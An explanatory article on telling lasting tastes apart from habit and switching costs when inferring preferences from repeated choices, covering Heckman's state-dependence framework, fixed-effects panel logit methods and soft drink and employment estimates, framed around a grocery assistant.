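# Separating Stable Preferences from Habit and Switching Costs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning

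## Why do people repeat their choices, and why does it matter for inferring preferences?

People who have chosen something once are more likely than others to choose it again. Economists have two explanations. One is heterogeneity, which means that people have lasting tastes that differ from one person to the next. The other is state dependence, which means that the earlier choice itself raises the chance of the later one, for example through habit or because switching is inconvenient. Both predict long runs of the same choice, and telling them apart is an old problem in econometrics.

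The problem now also comes up in software design. Suppose a woman has ordered the same coffee from an online grocer every week for a year, and the grocer wants an automated assistant to fill her basket. The assistant has only her past orders to go on. If she likes the coffee, it should keep buying it. But if she is merely used to it, and would have been just as happy with a cheaper one had she started there, copying her old orders only repeats a choice she first made by chance.

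Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the field of machine learning that tries to infer people's preferences from their behaviour. An IRL method looks for the reward function, a numerical score for actions in situations, that a person seems to have been maximising. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) trace the field to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell. The largest application they know of estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* that IRL usually assumes the person acts close to optimally. Under that assumption, a choice repeated out of habit looks the same as one repeated out of liking, unless the model has a term for habit.

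### True and spurious state dependence

The standard definitions of true and spurious state dependence come from labour economics. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, observed that people who have experienced an event (a job, an accident, a spell of unemployment) are more likely to experience it again. He called this state dependence true if the experience alters "preferences, prices, or constraints relevant to future choices", so that an otherwise identical person without the experience would behave differently later. He called it spurious if people differ in some lasting, unmeasured way that the event doesn't change. Past experience then predicts future experience only because it is a proxy for that difference.

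True state dependence covers more than psychological habit. Having worked may raise the wage a woman can earn, and that alone can keep her working. The coffee buyer may have bought a machine that takes only one brand of capsule. "Inertia" is a convenient word for any state dependence that favours repetition.

Heckman explained the distinction with four urn schemes. In each, every person has an urn of red and black balls and draws one ball per period. If the ball is red, the event happens to her.

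- Everyone has an identical urn and puts the ball back after each draw. The chance of red is the same for everybody, always, and past draws predict nothing.
- People have different urns, and again put the ball back. Someone who has drawn red nine times out of ten probably owns a mostly red urn, so her record helps to predict her next draw. But drawing does nothing to the urn. This is pure heterogeneity.
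- Everyone starts with the same urn, and each red draw adds extra red balls to it. Here the draw changes the odds of the next one, which is true state dependence.
- Everyone starts with the same urn, and after each draw a random handful of balls is swapped for others from a large common stock, whatever colour came up. Old draws still carry some information, because part of the old contents remains, but the information fades. Nothing here is caused by the draws. (Heckman's own estimates suggested that the unobserved influences on women's employment drift in roughly this way.)

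Heckman noted a case in which even a long record of draws cannot distinguish urns that differ from the start from urns changed by the draw. In the first set-up, an urn starts with one red and one black ball, and each ball drawn is put back with another of the same colour. The chance of drawing red twice is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. In the second, each member of a population has a fixed urn, and every share of red from 0 to 1 is equally common. The chance that a random member draws red twice is the average of the squared share, which is also 1/3. The two set-ups give the same probability for every sequence of any length, so no amount of data on draws can distinguish them. For example, red-red-black and red-black-red each have probability 1/12 in both set-ups, because the order of the draws carries no information in either.

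So a proof that data can distinguish taste from inertia has to assume something about how the past matters, usually that only the most recent choice does. Heckman's urn models include a version of this assumption, in which extra red balls go in at the first red draw of a run and come out when the run ends. He linked it to the fixed costs of entering the labour force, which a woman pays when she starts work and does not pay again while she keeps working.

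### Two populations with one estimate

To tell taste from inertia at all, one needs panel data, meaning records that follow the same people over several periods. Suppose a grocer has such records for a weekly choice between option 1 and option 0. The usual statistical model is the logit, in which a person's probability of choosing option 1 this week is

exp(α + γ × last week's choice) / (1 + exp(α + γ × last week's choice)),

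where last week's choice is 1 or 0. Put another way, the log-odds of option 1 are α after a week on option 0 and α + γ after a week on option 1. Honoré and Weidner (2021), in *Moment Conditions for Dynamic Panel Logit Models with Fixed Effects*, study this model with further explanatory variables added. The number α is the fixed effect. Each person has her own, and the model makes no assumption about how the α's are distributed across people or how they relate to the choices with which people start. The inertia parameter γ is common to everyone; a γ of 1 multiplies the odds of option 1 by about 2.7 when the person had it last time. In machine learning the same rule goes by the name softmax, and it gives each option a probability proportional to the exponential of its value.

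Now imagine two populations.

Population 1 has no inertia. Half the people choose option 1 with probability 0.9 every week, and the other half choose it with probability 0.1. Nine in ten of those who bought option 1 last week therefore belong to the half that likes it. The proportion of last week's option 1 buyers who buy it again is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Among those who bought option 0 last week, the proportion who buy option 1 this week is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18.

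In population 2, everyone is alike and has inertia. Each person chooses option 1 with probability 0.82 if she had it last week and 0.18 if she did not. Half start on each option.

An analyst who pools everyone in each population and fits a logit with a single intercept gets the same estimate of γ for both. The log-odds of choosing option 1 are 1.52 after a choice of option 1 and −1.52 after a choice of option 0, and the estimate of γ is the difference, about 3.03. This is correct for population 2, but the true value in population 1 is zero.

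| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed effects α | 2.20 for half, −2.20 for half | −1.52 for everyone |
| True γ | 0 | 3.03 |
| Chance of option 1 after option 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Chance of option 1 after option 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| γ from the pooled logit | 3.03 | 3.03 |

The −1.52 in population 2 describes people after a week on option 0, so it may include a tendency to repeat option 0 and does not show that they dislike option 1. If their tendency to repeat option 1 after a week on it is equally strong, they have no preference between the two.

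More customers would not help the pooled analyst, because the two populations match exactly on every pair of adjacent weeks, although longer histories differ. Heckman explained the problem in terms of regression. Without individual intercepts, the differences between people go into the error term. This term is then correlated with past choices, because people with a high propensity to choose something are also the ones who chose it before. As a result, the regression overestimates the effect of past choices. Heckman's remedy was to give each person her own intercept.

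Estimating all those intercepts from short records biases γ downward instead. Honoré and Weidner simulated people with a true γ of 1, observed for three periods after a starting choice. When intercepts varied between people, a logit that ignored this variation overstated γ. A logit that estimated a separate intercept for each person overfitted, because each intercept rested on only three observations, and it put γ far too low. Econometricians call this the incidental parameters problem, and it is why they look for ways to estimate γ without estimating anyone's α.

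### What happens when the default changes

The difference between the two populations matters once the assistant acts. Suppose it puts option 1 in every basket for one week and then lets customers choose again, and that receiving an item has the same effect on a person as choosing it. In population 1, the intervention doesn't affect later choices. The next week, half of all customers take option 1, as before, and nine in ten of those who like option 0 return to it. In population 2, 82 percent take option 1 the following week, then 70 percent, then 63 percent, and the share takes about ten weeks to settle within one percentage point of half. *Estimation of Random-Coefficient Dynamic Panel Data Models with a Fixed T* (2026) notes that whether a temporary policy intervention has a lasting effect depends on the strength of true state dependence.

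If the designers wrongly attribute population 1's repeated choices to habit, they will expect customers to settle into whatever the default is, and half of those customers will get something they do not want. If they wrongly attribute population 2's repeated choices to stable preferences, the mistake is harder to notice. The assistant moves everyone to option 1, sees 82 percent stay there, and counts this as evidence that they like it. It would have inferred the same preference for option 0 if it had moved everyone there instead.

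The same question arises in employment policy. Heckman cited a dispute over whether short-term measures to create jobs lower unemployment in the long run. Edmund Phelps had argued that they do, because people who stay in work keep gaining useful experience. Cripps and Tarling assumed that some people are simply more prone to unemployment and that a spell out of work does not make another more likely, so a temporary jobs programme would have no long-term effect. The two sides could agree about who was out of work last year and this year and still disagree about whether the programme was worth funding.

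### How large is the error in real data?

Heckman applied his method to the employment of married women in the United States. His sample from the Michigan Panel Survey of Income Dynamics had 198 white women aged 45 to 59 in 1968 and 332 aged 30 to 44, each of whom had the same husband throughout. Most of the older women made the same choice in 1968, 1969 and 1970. Of the 198, 78 worked in all three years and 87 worked in none.

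He then estimated how much recent work experience raised the probability of working now, controlling for education, children, other family income and local unemployment. He used a probit model rather than a logit, so his coefficients can be compared with each other but not with the γ of 3.03 above. When he assumed that women had no lasting unmeasured differences, the coefficient for the older group was 1.46. When he let unmeasured influences persist from year to year, it fell to 0.136. Ignoring heterogeneity had therefore exaggerated the effect of past work by a factor of about ten. The simpler model also forecast badly, predicting too much movement in and out of work and too few women who always or never worked.

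The remaining effect was small and hard to measure. For the older women, the estimate of 0.136 was not significantly different from zero on an ordinary significance test, but a likelihood-ratio test, which Heckman preferred here, rejected zero at the ten percent level. He tentatively concluded that past work did matter for them. He found no such evidence for the younger group. In a separate calculation on a wider sample, he attributed 49 percent of the state dependence to the effect of experience on wages and the rest to other causes, including fixed costs and psychological reinforcement. That split depends on local unemployment affecting women's work only through wages, an assumption he admitted "could easily be challenged".

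Researchers continued to disagree about how much each of the two explanations contributes. *Classification error in dynamic discrete choice models* reports that Hyslop found in 1999 a much smaller role for heterogeneity in women's employment once he let the unexplained part of each year's decision carry over into the next. It also re-examined his result, allowing for mistakes in recording who was working, and found that fairly few mistakes were enough to overturn his conclusions.

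Soft drink purchases, which are closer to the coffee example, show a gap as wide as Heckman's. Dano, Honoré and Weidner (2026), in *Dynamic Panel Multinomial Logit Models*, examined 47,933 purchases by 8,100 American households in 2019, sorted into five categories such as cola and citrus. In 59 percent of cases the household bought the same category as the time before. In a logit without fixed effects, the inertia parameters were between 1.5 and 2.5, even with controls for income, household size and race. With a fixed effect for each household and category, they fell to between 0.02 and 0.29, while the estimated effect of price hardly changed. For cola the inertia parameter fell from 1.52 to 0.14, so a previous cola purchase multiplied the odds of another by about 4.6 on the first estimate and by 1.15 on the second.

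According to these figures, most of the repetition in soft drink buying reflects what households like, so an assistant that reordered the usual cola would usually be right. But it would still have no estimate of how much any one household likes cola. Dano and colleagues treat the fixed effects, which represent households' tastes, as nuisance parameters. Their method works because the tastes cancel out of the equations, so it never estimates them.

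## How can short choice histories reveal inertia when tastes are unknown?

To measure inertia without knowing anyone's tastes, econometricians compare people who made the same choices in a different order. The statistician David Cox and the econometrician Gary Chamberlain worked out this comparison for a choice between two options. It is needed because two more direct methods fail. One estimates each person's taste along with the inertia parameter γ, and the other assumes how tastes are distributed.

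### Estimating everyone's taste at once

Heckman's remedy gives each person a separate intercept α. Statisticians call these intercepts incidental parameters because their number grows with the sample and they are not of interest in themselves.

Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott showed in 1948 that incidental parameters can distort estimates of the parameters of interest. Chamberlain (1984), in *Panel Data*, restated one of their examples using farms. An analyst wants to know how much a farm's output varies from season to season because of chance events such as rainfall, and gives each farm its own intercept to account for soil quality. With two seasons per farm, the maximum likelihood estimate of this variance approaches half its true value as the number of farms grows. The estimate is too low because each intercept is fitted to the same two seasons used to measure deviations from it, which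 makes those deviations too small.

In a logit the error can go the other way. Suppose that customers have no inertia, that a grocer observes each of them for two weeks, and that a promotion in the second week raises the log-odds of option 1 by β. Customers who choose the same option twice provide no information about β, because an extreme enough intercept fits their choices perfectly. Everyone else bought option 1 exactly once. For these customers, the best-fitting intercept puts the log-odds at minus half the estimated effect in the first week and plus half in the second. Their true odds of having bought it in the promoted week are exp(β), so the estimated effect must be 2β to match. Chamberlain credits this doubling result to the statistician Erling Andersen.

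The estimate of inertia is biased downward. If a customer bought option 1 only once in three weeks, and did so before the last week, she must have chosen option 0 the following week. Her record then shows a switch away from option 1 and no repeat purchase of it. An intercept fitted to the same three weeks makes this look like a dislike of repeating. Chamberlain gives the size of the bias for a linear model with a starting value and two later ones. If the process is in a steady state, the estimate of a true effect β converges to (β − 1)/2, so an effect of zero is estimated as −0.5.

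The bias is large for the two populations of grocery customers. Suppose the grocer has data on unlimited customers, with a starting choice and three later choices for each, and that starting choices in population 1 follow the same probabilities as later ones. Fitting one intercept per person then gives an estimated γ of about −2.9 in population 1, where the true value is 0, and about 0.33 in population 2, where the true value is 3.03. The analyst would conclude that the first population seeks variety and that the second has hardly any inertia.

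Longer records reduce the bias, but adding more customers does not. *Fixed Effect Estimation of Large T* (2017) gives the rule of thumb that the bias is of the order of the number of parameters divided by the number of observations. With one intercept per customer, that is roughly one divided by the number of choices per customer. Econometricians have developed corrections for the bias, but *An Exponential Class of Dynamic Binary Choice Panel Data Models* reports that these still need fairly long records to work well. A grocer with several years of weekly orders might therefore be able to use individual intercepts, provided that tastes stay the same for that long.

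### The first observed choice

The other direct method treats tastes as random draws from some distribution, such as a bell curve, and estimates the distribution instead of each person's α. This removes most of the parameters, but the analyst needs to know how tastes relate to the first recorded choices, which may depend on earlier ones. A customer who has option 1 when the records begin may like it, or she may have it because she had it the week before, and so on back to a first order that the grocer never saw. Econometricians call this the initial conditions problem.

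Suppose an analyst of population 1 assumes that starting choices are unrelated to taste. Under that assumption, if there were no inertia, half of the customers on each starting option would choose option 1 the following week. Instead, 82 percent of those who started on option 1 choose it, compared with 18 percent of those who started on option 0. Because the analyst has ruled out taste as the cause of this gap, they must attribute it to inertia, even though population 1 has none.

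One remedy is to let the assumed distribution of tastes depend on the starting choice, an approach that Dano, Honoré and Weidner (2025), in *Binary choice logit models with general fixed effects*, trace to Yair Mundlak. The analyst must still guess the form of that dependence. Aguirregabiria, Gu and Luo (2018), in *Sufficient Statistics for Unobserved Heterogeneity in Structural Dynamic Logit Models*, point out that the data do not determine the joint distribution of tastes and starting choices without such an assumption, and that a wrong guess can cause serious bias.

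### Two histories that differ only in order

The fixed-effects method requires no guess because it compares only customers with the same starting choice. Among customers who start on option 0 and make three more choices, some have history A = {0|0,1,1} and others have history B = {0|1,0,1}. Both groups chose option 1 twice and ended on it, so their histories differ only in order. Customers with history A bought option 1 in two consecutive weeks, while those with history B went back to option 0 in between.

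Under the logit model, a person with taste intercept α makes these choices with the following probabilities.

| Week | History A | History B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 after 0: 1 / (1 + exp(α)) | 1 after 0: exp(α) / (1 + exp(α)) |
| 2 | 1 after 0: exp(α) / (1 + exp(α)) | 0 after 1: 1 / (1 + exp(α + γ)) |
| 3 | 1 after 1: exp(α + γ) / (1 + exp(α + γ)) | 1 after 0: exp(α) / (1 + exp(α)) |

Multiplying down each column gives the probability of the whole history:

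P(A) = exp(α) × exp(α + γ) / [(1 + exp(α))² × (1 + exp(α + γ))]

P(B) = exp(α) × exp(α) / [(1 + exp(α))² × (1 + exp(α + γ))]

The denominators are identical. Dividing one probability by the other leaves

P(A) / P(B) = exp(α + γ) / exp(α) = exp(γ).

The intercept cancels, so A is exp(γ) times as likely as B for every customer, even though a customer who loves option 1 and one who rarely buys it have very different chances of producing either history. The same ratio holds for any mixture of such customers. It therefore does not matter which kinds started on option 0, and the initial conditions problem disappears as well.

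In population 1, a customer who likes option 1 produces history A with probability 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 and history B with probability 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.081. For a customer who likes option 0, both probabilities are 0.009. The ratio of A's probability to B's is 1 for both customers, so its logarithm, γ, is 0. In population 2, history A has probability 0.82 × 0.18 × 0.82 = 0.121 and history B has probability 0.18 × 0.18 × 0.18 = 0.0058. The ratio, calculated before rounding these probabilities, is about 20.75, and its logarithm is about 3.03.

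| Estimate of γ with unlimited customers | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One intercept for everybody | 3.03 | 3.03 |
| One intercept per person, three choices each | −2.9 | 0.33 |
| Logarithm of the ratio of A to B | 0 | 3.03 |
| True value | 0 | 3.03 |

The same comparison works with the options swapped. Among customers who start on option 1, {1|1,0,0} is exp(γ) times as likely as {1|0,1,0}. The cancellation in both cases depends on the logit form of the choice probabilities.

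### The general result

The idea of cancelling out personal differences also comes from educational testing. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch modelled the log-odds of a right answer on an intelligence test as the person's ability plus the question's easiness. Among people with the same number of right answers, ability has no influence on which questions they got right, so one can compare how easy the questions are without estimating anyone's ability.

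In this model the number of right answers is a sufficient statistic for ability. In general, a summary of a person's record is a sufficient statistic for a fixed effect if, among records with the same summary, the probability of each one does not depend on the fixed effect.

With inertia, the number of 1s alone is no longer sufficient. Suppose a record has a given number of choices after the starting one. Let N be the number of 1s among those later choices, D the last choice minus the starting choice, and C the number of times that option 1 directly follows option 1. The logarithm of the record's probability is then

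N × a + D × b + C × γ + c,

where a, b and c depend on the person's α and on γ, but are the same for all her possible records of that length.

Choosing option 1 adds α to the logarithm, plus γ if the person had option 1 the week before. The denominator for each week is 1 + exp(α) if she enters the week with option 0 and 1 + exp(α + γ) if she enters it with option 1. She enters N − D weeks with option 1, because the starting choice leads into a week and the last choice does not. N and D therefore fix every term that contains α. Two histories with the same N and D can differ in probability only through C, and each additional 1 that follows a 1 multiplies the probability by exp(γ). Histories A and B both have N = 2 and D = 1, but C is 1 for A and 0 for B.

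Cox (1958) studied sequences of 0s and 1s in which earlier terms may affect the chance of a 1. According to Dano and colleagues, Chamberlain built on this work in 1978 to estimate γ when only the previous choice matters. In *Heterogeneity, omitted variable bias, and duration dependence* (1985), he used the number of 1s, the first choice and the last choice as the sufficient statistic. Aguirregabiria and colleagues later proved that the first and last choices matter only through their difference, so N and D are enough. This smaller statistic allows comparisons between people with different first choices, but those comparisons add no information about γ.

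Aguirregabiria and colleagues note that a person's complete history is always a sufficient statistic. Conditioning on it is useless, however, because no two different histories share the same value, which leaves nothing to compare. The hard part is finding a summary that removes the fixed effect but still leaves some variation in C.

To estimate γ from records of any length, the analyst groups people who have the same starting choice, N and D. Within a group, each record's probability is proportional to exp(γ × C), and the analyst uses conditional maximum likelihood to find the γ that makes the observed records most likely. In the group that contains only A and B, the expected share of people with history A is exp(γ) / (1 + exp(γ)), which is half in population 1 and 95 percent in population 2. *Panel Data Discrete Choice Models with Lagged Dependent Variables* (Honoré and Kyriazidou, 2000)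 gives stronger conditions under which the analyst can also include variables such as prices.

Some groups contain different records with the same C, and comparing how often these occur provides a check on the model. The records {0|1,0,0} and {0|0,1,0} each contain one switch to option 1, one switch back and one repetition of option 0. If only the previous choice matters, each person is equally likely to produce either, even if people differ in their inertia as well as their tastes. A clear difference in frequency would mean that choices from further back also matter, or that something else changes from week to week. Chamberlain proposed a similar test.

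### Why three choices, and whose records count?

With only two choices after the starting one, the comparison fails. The natural candidates are {0|0,1} and {0|1,0}, which both contain a single 1. But a person with the history {0|0,1} enters both weeks with option 0, while a person with the history {0|1,0} enters the second week with option 1. The denominators no longer match, and the ratio of the two probabilities is

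(1 + exp(α + γ)) / (1 + exp(α)),

which depends on α. A third choice solves the problem because both histories can then end with the same option, after the same number of weeks entered with each.

Honoré and Weidner proved that no formula of this kind exists for two choices. Such a formula would give each possible record a weight, which may depend on γ, so that the weighted average is zero for every α. A person with a very large α almost always chooses option 1 twice, so the weight on that record must be zero. The weight on choosing option 0 twice must also be zero, because a person with a very negative α almost always does so. Only the two mixed records remain, and unless γ is zero, the ratio of their probabilities varies with α, so no fixed nonzero weights can make them cancel for every α.

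If γ is positive, the ratio lies between 1, for people who strongly dislike option 1, and exp(γ), for people who strongly like it. In population 2 the ratio is about 4.56, so even an analyst who knew nothing about tastes could conclude that γ is at least ln 4.56, or about 1.52. In population 1 the ratio is 1, so γ must be zero. Two later choices can therefore distinguish these two populations, but they give only a lower bound on the inertia in population 2.

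People who never switch don't help to estimate γ, however long their records are. Someone who chose option 1 every time may have a strong taste for it, strong inertia or both, and no other record has the same N and D as theirs. In short panels, many people who do switch don't help either. With three choices after the starting one, there are 16 possible records, and only four (A, B and their mirror images) help to estimate γ.

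This discards a lot of data. In population 1, only about 3 percent of customers have one of the four useful records. With 1,000 customers, the grocer would have around 32 such records, and a 95 percent confidence interval for γ would run from roughly −0.7 to 0.7. That is narrow enough to reject the pooled estimate of 3.03, but too wide to rule out a moderate habit. Longer records also help here, since about 30 percent of population 1 would contribute after ten choices instead of three.

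The loss would have been severe in Heckman's data on married women, where 165 of the 198 in the older group made the same choice in all three years. Three years also give only a starting choice and two later ones, and the comparison of A with B requires three later choices.

The estimate of γ therefore comes entirely from people whose choices sometimes change, and it applies to everyone else only if inertia is equally strong in everyone. The woman who has ordered the same coffee every week for a year adds nothing to the grocer's estimate with her 52 identical orders, so whatever the assistant assumes about the strength of her habit has to come from customers who behave differently.

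## What if there are prices, changing circumstances and many options?

The comparison of histories A and B assumes that only a customer's last choice changes from week to week. Real grocers change prices, run promotions and sell more than two kinds of coffee. When prices change, the terms that contain a customer's fixed effect α no longer cancel.

### How a discount spoils the comparison

Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the discounts on option 1 in the three weeks after the starting choice, and let β be the amount by which one unit of discount raises the log-odds of choosing it. In week 2, for example, the log-odds are α + βx₂ for a customer who had option 0 the week before and α + γ + βx₂ for one who had option 1. For A = {0|0,1,1} and B = {0|1,0,1}, the ratio P(A) / P(B) is now

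exp(γ + β(x₂ − x₁)) × [(1 + exp(α + γ + βx₂)) × (1 + exp(α + βx₃))] / [(1 + exp(α + βx₂)) × (1 + exp(α + γ + βx₃))].

The long fraction comes from the denominators of the choice probabilities. A customer with history A enters week 2 with option 0 and week 3 with option 1, while a customer with history B does the opposite. Without discounts the order makes no difference, because each enters one of the two weeks with option 1. If the discount differs between weeks 2 and 3, the order makes a difference that depends on α.

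Suppose the grocer discounts option 1 in week 3 only, which adds 1 to the log-odds. In population 2, where everyone has the same taste and γ is 3.03, the ratio of A to B falls from 20.75 to 11.28. An analyst who ignored the discount would estimate γ at 2.42. For customers with a very strong taste for or against option 1, the ratio would stay close to 20.75, so no single correction works for everyone.

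A more detailed sufficient statistic does not help. If the discount is different every week, the denominators of two histories match only when the customer starts each week with the same previous choice in both. The histories can then differ only in the last choice, which changes the number of 1s, so α does not cancel. The only sufficient statistic is therefore the complete history, which leaves no two different histories to compare.

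### Using only weeks with equal prices

The long fraction equals 1 whenever x₂ = x₃, so Honoré and Kyriazidou use only customers who faced the same price in weeks 2 and 3. For these customers, A is exp(γ + β(x₂ − x₁)) times as likely as B. The price in week 1 can differ because both histories enter that week with the same starting choice. It must differ for some customers, or β can't be estimated.

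Exact matches are easy to find if a shop has only a few price levels, or if a researcher sets the prices in an experiment. When prices vary continuously, hardly anyone faces the same price twice. In that case, Honoré and Kyriazidou give each customer a weight that shrinks as the gap between the two prices grows, and they require closer matches as the sample gets larger.

The matching estimator converges slowly. Ordinarily, a study needs four times as many people to halve its error. With a standard weighting function, the matching estimator needs about 5.7 times as many with one continuous covariate and 16 times as many with four. In simulations, Honoré and Kyriazidou found that adding three irrelevant covariates reduced precision only slightly. Strong inertia was a bigger problem. Near matches cancel only part of the long fraction, and the bias grew sharply as γ rose.

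Matching also makes it impossible to control for general changes over time. If a heatwave in week 3 makes everyone less keen on coffee, no customer's week 2 matches their week 3. Seasonal effects are an exception, because with quarterly data and at least seven observations per person, the analyst can compare the same quarter in different years.

### Weights that cancel for every taste

Functional differencing, which the econometrician Stéphane Bonhomme introduced in 2012, is a more general approach that does not require two histories whose probabilities have a constant ratio. Like the proof that two later choices are too few, it gives every possible history a weight, chosen so that the weighted sum of the probabilities is zero for every α. Comparing A with B is a simple case, with a weight of 1 on A, −exp(γ) on B and zero on every other history.

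The weights may depend on prices, β and γ, but not on α. At the true β and γ, the average weight across customers is therefore zero, whatever their mix of tastes. Econometricians call this a moment condition and estimate β and γ by looking for values that satisfy it.

Honoré and Weidner found such weights for three choices after the starting one, with any prices. They calculated the probabilities of the eight possible histories for many values of α and checked by computer which weights cancelled for every value. They always found two independent sets of weights for each starting choice, and then used computer algebra to find the formulas. The table shows one set, for customers who start on option 0. Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of choosing option 1 in weeks 1 and 2 after having option 0, and q₂ and q₃ are the probabilities of choosing it in weeks 2 and 3 after having option 1.

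| Later choices | Probability | Weight | Weight × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0,1,0 | (1 − p₁) p₂ (1 − q₃) | exp(β(x₁ − x₂)) | p₁ (1 − p₂) (1 − q₃) |
| 0,1,1 | (1 − p₁) p₂ q₃ | exp(β(x₁ − x₃) − γ) | p₁ p₂ (1 − q₃) |
| 1,0, then either | p₁ (1 − q₂) | −1 | −p₁ (1 − q₂) |
| 1,1,0 | p₁ q₂ (1 − q₃) | exp(β(x₃ − x₂)) − 1 | p₁ (1 − q₂) q₃ − p₁ q₂ (1 − q₃) |
| All others | | 0 | 0 |

The weight in the first row is the odds of option 1 in week 1 divided by its odds in week 2. Multiplying by it turns 1 − p₁ into p₁ and p₂ into 1 − p₂. The weights in the second and fourth rows work the same way.

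The terms in the last column sum to zero for every α. The first two rows sum to p₁(1 − q₃), and adding the fourth row's −p₁q₂(1 − q₃) gives p₁(1 − q₂)(1 − q₃). The remaining terms, −p₁(1 − q₂) and p₁(1 − q₂)q₃, sum to −p₁(1 − q₂)(1 − q₃), which cancels it.

In population 2 with the week 3 discount, the four rows are 0.0110, 0.0024, −0.0324 and 0.0190, which sum to zero at γ = 3.03. At γ = 0 the sum would be about 0.048, so the analyst would reject γ = 0.

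One condition cannot determine both β and γ, but conditions from groups of customers with different discount patterns can. Suppose one group's discount was smallest in week 1 and largest in week 2, and another group had the opposite pattern. Trying a higher γ lowers the average weight in both groups, while trying a higher β lowers it in the first group and raises it in the second. If two different pairs of values satisfied the condition in both groups, the pair with the higher γ would need a lower β in the first group and a higher β in the second, which is impossible. Honoré and Weidner prove the same result for any number of covariates, provided they vary enough.

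The number of conditions grows quickly with the length of the records. With T choices after the starting one, there are 2^T possible histories and, in general, 2^T − 2T independent sets of weights. This gives no sets for two choices, two sets for three choices and 22 sets for five. Dano (2023), in *Transition Probabilities and Moment Restrictions in Dynamic Fixed Effects Logit Models*, explains why. The probabilities of all the histories are combinations of only 2T functions of α, which are essentially the chances of moving from one option to another in each week. The remaining dimensions do not depend on α.

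Because these conditions hold for any prices, the error shrinks at the ordinary rate, and the analyst can control for changes over time. Estimates based on them still require large samples. When Honoré and Weidner simulated people with a true γ of 1 and ten covariates, the median estimate was 1.37 with 500 people and 1.01 with 8,000.

They also applied the method to 8,274 young Americans, counting someone as employed if they had worked at least 1,000 hours in the past year. They controlled for children, marriage, the spouse's income and the calendar year. The estimated γ was 2.80 without fixed effects, 0.77 with an intercept estimated for each person, and 1.42 with the moment conditions. Differences between people therefore account for much of the persistence in employment, but a good deal of inertia remains, since a γ of 1.42 means that having worked last year multiplies the odds of working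 this year by about four.

### When the last two choices matter

The moment conditions also helped explain a puzzle about habits that last longer than a week. Suppose the log-odds rise by γ₁ if the customer had option 1 last week and by γ₂ if she had it the week before that. Chamberlain showed that the conditional likelihood for this model contains γ₂ but not γ₁. The denominators now depend on the last two choices together, so they cancel only between histories that contain each pair of consecutive choices equally often. Once α has cancelled, γ₁ could affect the comparison only through the number of times option 1 follows option 1, which is the same in both histories.

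It might seem to follow that the data cannot determine γ₁. But Honoré and Kyriazidou (2019), in *Identification in Binary Response Panel Data Models*, ran numerical calculations which suggested that two starting choices and three later ones determine both coefficients. Honoré and Weidner then found formulas that do so. When prices do not change, customers who had option 0 in both starting weeks satisfy

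P(0,1,0) + exp(−γ₁) × P(0,1,1) = P(1,0, then either).

The analyst can observe how common each of these histories is and solve for γ₁, then use customers with a different pair of starting choices to find γ₂. The ratio between any two of these three probabilities depends on α, so the analyst can't find the equation by searching for matching pairs. If prices change freely, the method needs four later choices instead of three.

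In the employment data, this model gave a γ₁ of 1.30 and a γ₂ of 0.65. Having worked two years ago therefore made work more likely now, even among people with the same fixed effect and the same employment status last year.

### More than two options

With several options, each person has a fixed effect for every option, and there are far more histories to weigh. In October 2026, Dano and colleagues published a way to construct the weights by reassigning a person's choices to different weeks. Suppose a household starts with cola, then buys citrus in week 1, cola in week 2 and citrus in week 3. One reassignment keeps each week's previous purchase as it was but moves the second purchase to week 1, the third to week 2 and the first to week 3.

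| Week | Previous purchase | Actual purchase | Reassigned purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cola | Citrus | Cola |
| 2 | Citrus | Cola | Citrus |
| 3 | Cola | Citrus | Citrus |

The actual and reassigned purchases both consist of one cola and two citrus drinks, so the household's tastes contribute equally to the two probabilities. The denominators are also equal, because they depend only on the previous purchase, that week's prices and the household's tastes. The ratio of the reassigned probability to the actual one, S, therefore depends only on inertia and prices. If prices are constant, S is exp(γ for cola + γ for citrus) in this example, because the reassigned purchases repeat the previous one in weeks 1 and 2 and the actual purchases never do.

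The reassigned probabilities also describe a possible process, which generates the second purchase from the starting one, then the first from the second, and then the third from the first. Under this process, the chance that the second purchase is cola equals the chance that the first purchase is cola in the actual model. So among households with the same starting purchase and the same prices, the average of S, counted as zero for households whose second purchase was not cola, must equal the share whose first purchase was cola. This moment condition contains no fixed effects, and the same condition holds for every other category. Households with different prices can all contribute to the estimate because S accounts for the prices each household faced.

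In the most general version, each combination of previous and current option has its own inertia parameter, which makes 25 for five options. The data cannot determine all of them, for two reasons.

- Suppose that having bought cola last time raises the value of every option by the same amount. This changes no choice, so it leaves no trace in the data.
- Suppose that the value of citrus rises by the same amount whatever the household bought last time. This looks exactly like a stronger taste for citrus.

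To remove the ambiguity, Dano and colleagues pick a reference option and set to zero every parameter for which it is the previous or current choice. With five options, this leaves 16 parameters. They also set each person's fixed effect for the reference option to zero. If each option has its own price coefficient, they set the reference option's to zero too.

With two options, there is only one inertia parameter, which combines the tendencies to repeat option 1 and option 0. With three or more, the analyst can separate the tendencies to repeat each option by assuming that a past purchase affects only the value of buying the same thing again. Dano and colleagues made this assumption in their study of soft drinks, so they did not need to normalise the inertia parameters.

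### What the soft drink purchases show

In the soft drink data, 59 percent of purchases were repeat purchases, with shares ranging from 66 percent for cola to 49 percent for citrus drinks. Dano and colleagues used households with at least four purchases and treated every run of four consecutive purchases as a short record, with one starting purchase and three later ones. The table compares their estimates with those from a logit without fixed effects on the same households. Standard errors are in brackets.

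| Category | Share repeated | Inertia without fixed effects | Inertia with fixed effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cola | 66% | 1.52 (0.05) | 0.14 (0.06) |
| Root beer and ginger | 54% | 1.61 (0.07) | 0.16 (0.08) |
| Citrus | 49% | 1.54 (0.07) | 0.02 (0.08) |
| Unique flavour | 54% | 2.52 (0.11) | 0.29 (0.11) |
| Other | 62% | 1.64 (0.06) | 0.08 (0.07) |

With fixed effects, inertia differs significantly from zero in three of the five categories, and it is small in all of them. The largest estimate is for unique flavours, where a previous purchase multiplies the odds of another by only 1.34. Without fixed effects, it multiplies them by about 12.

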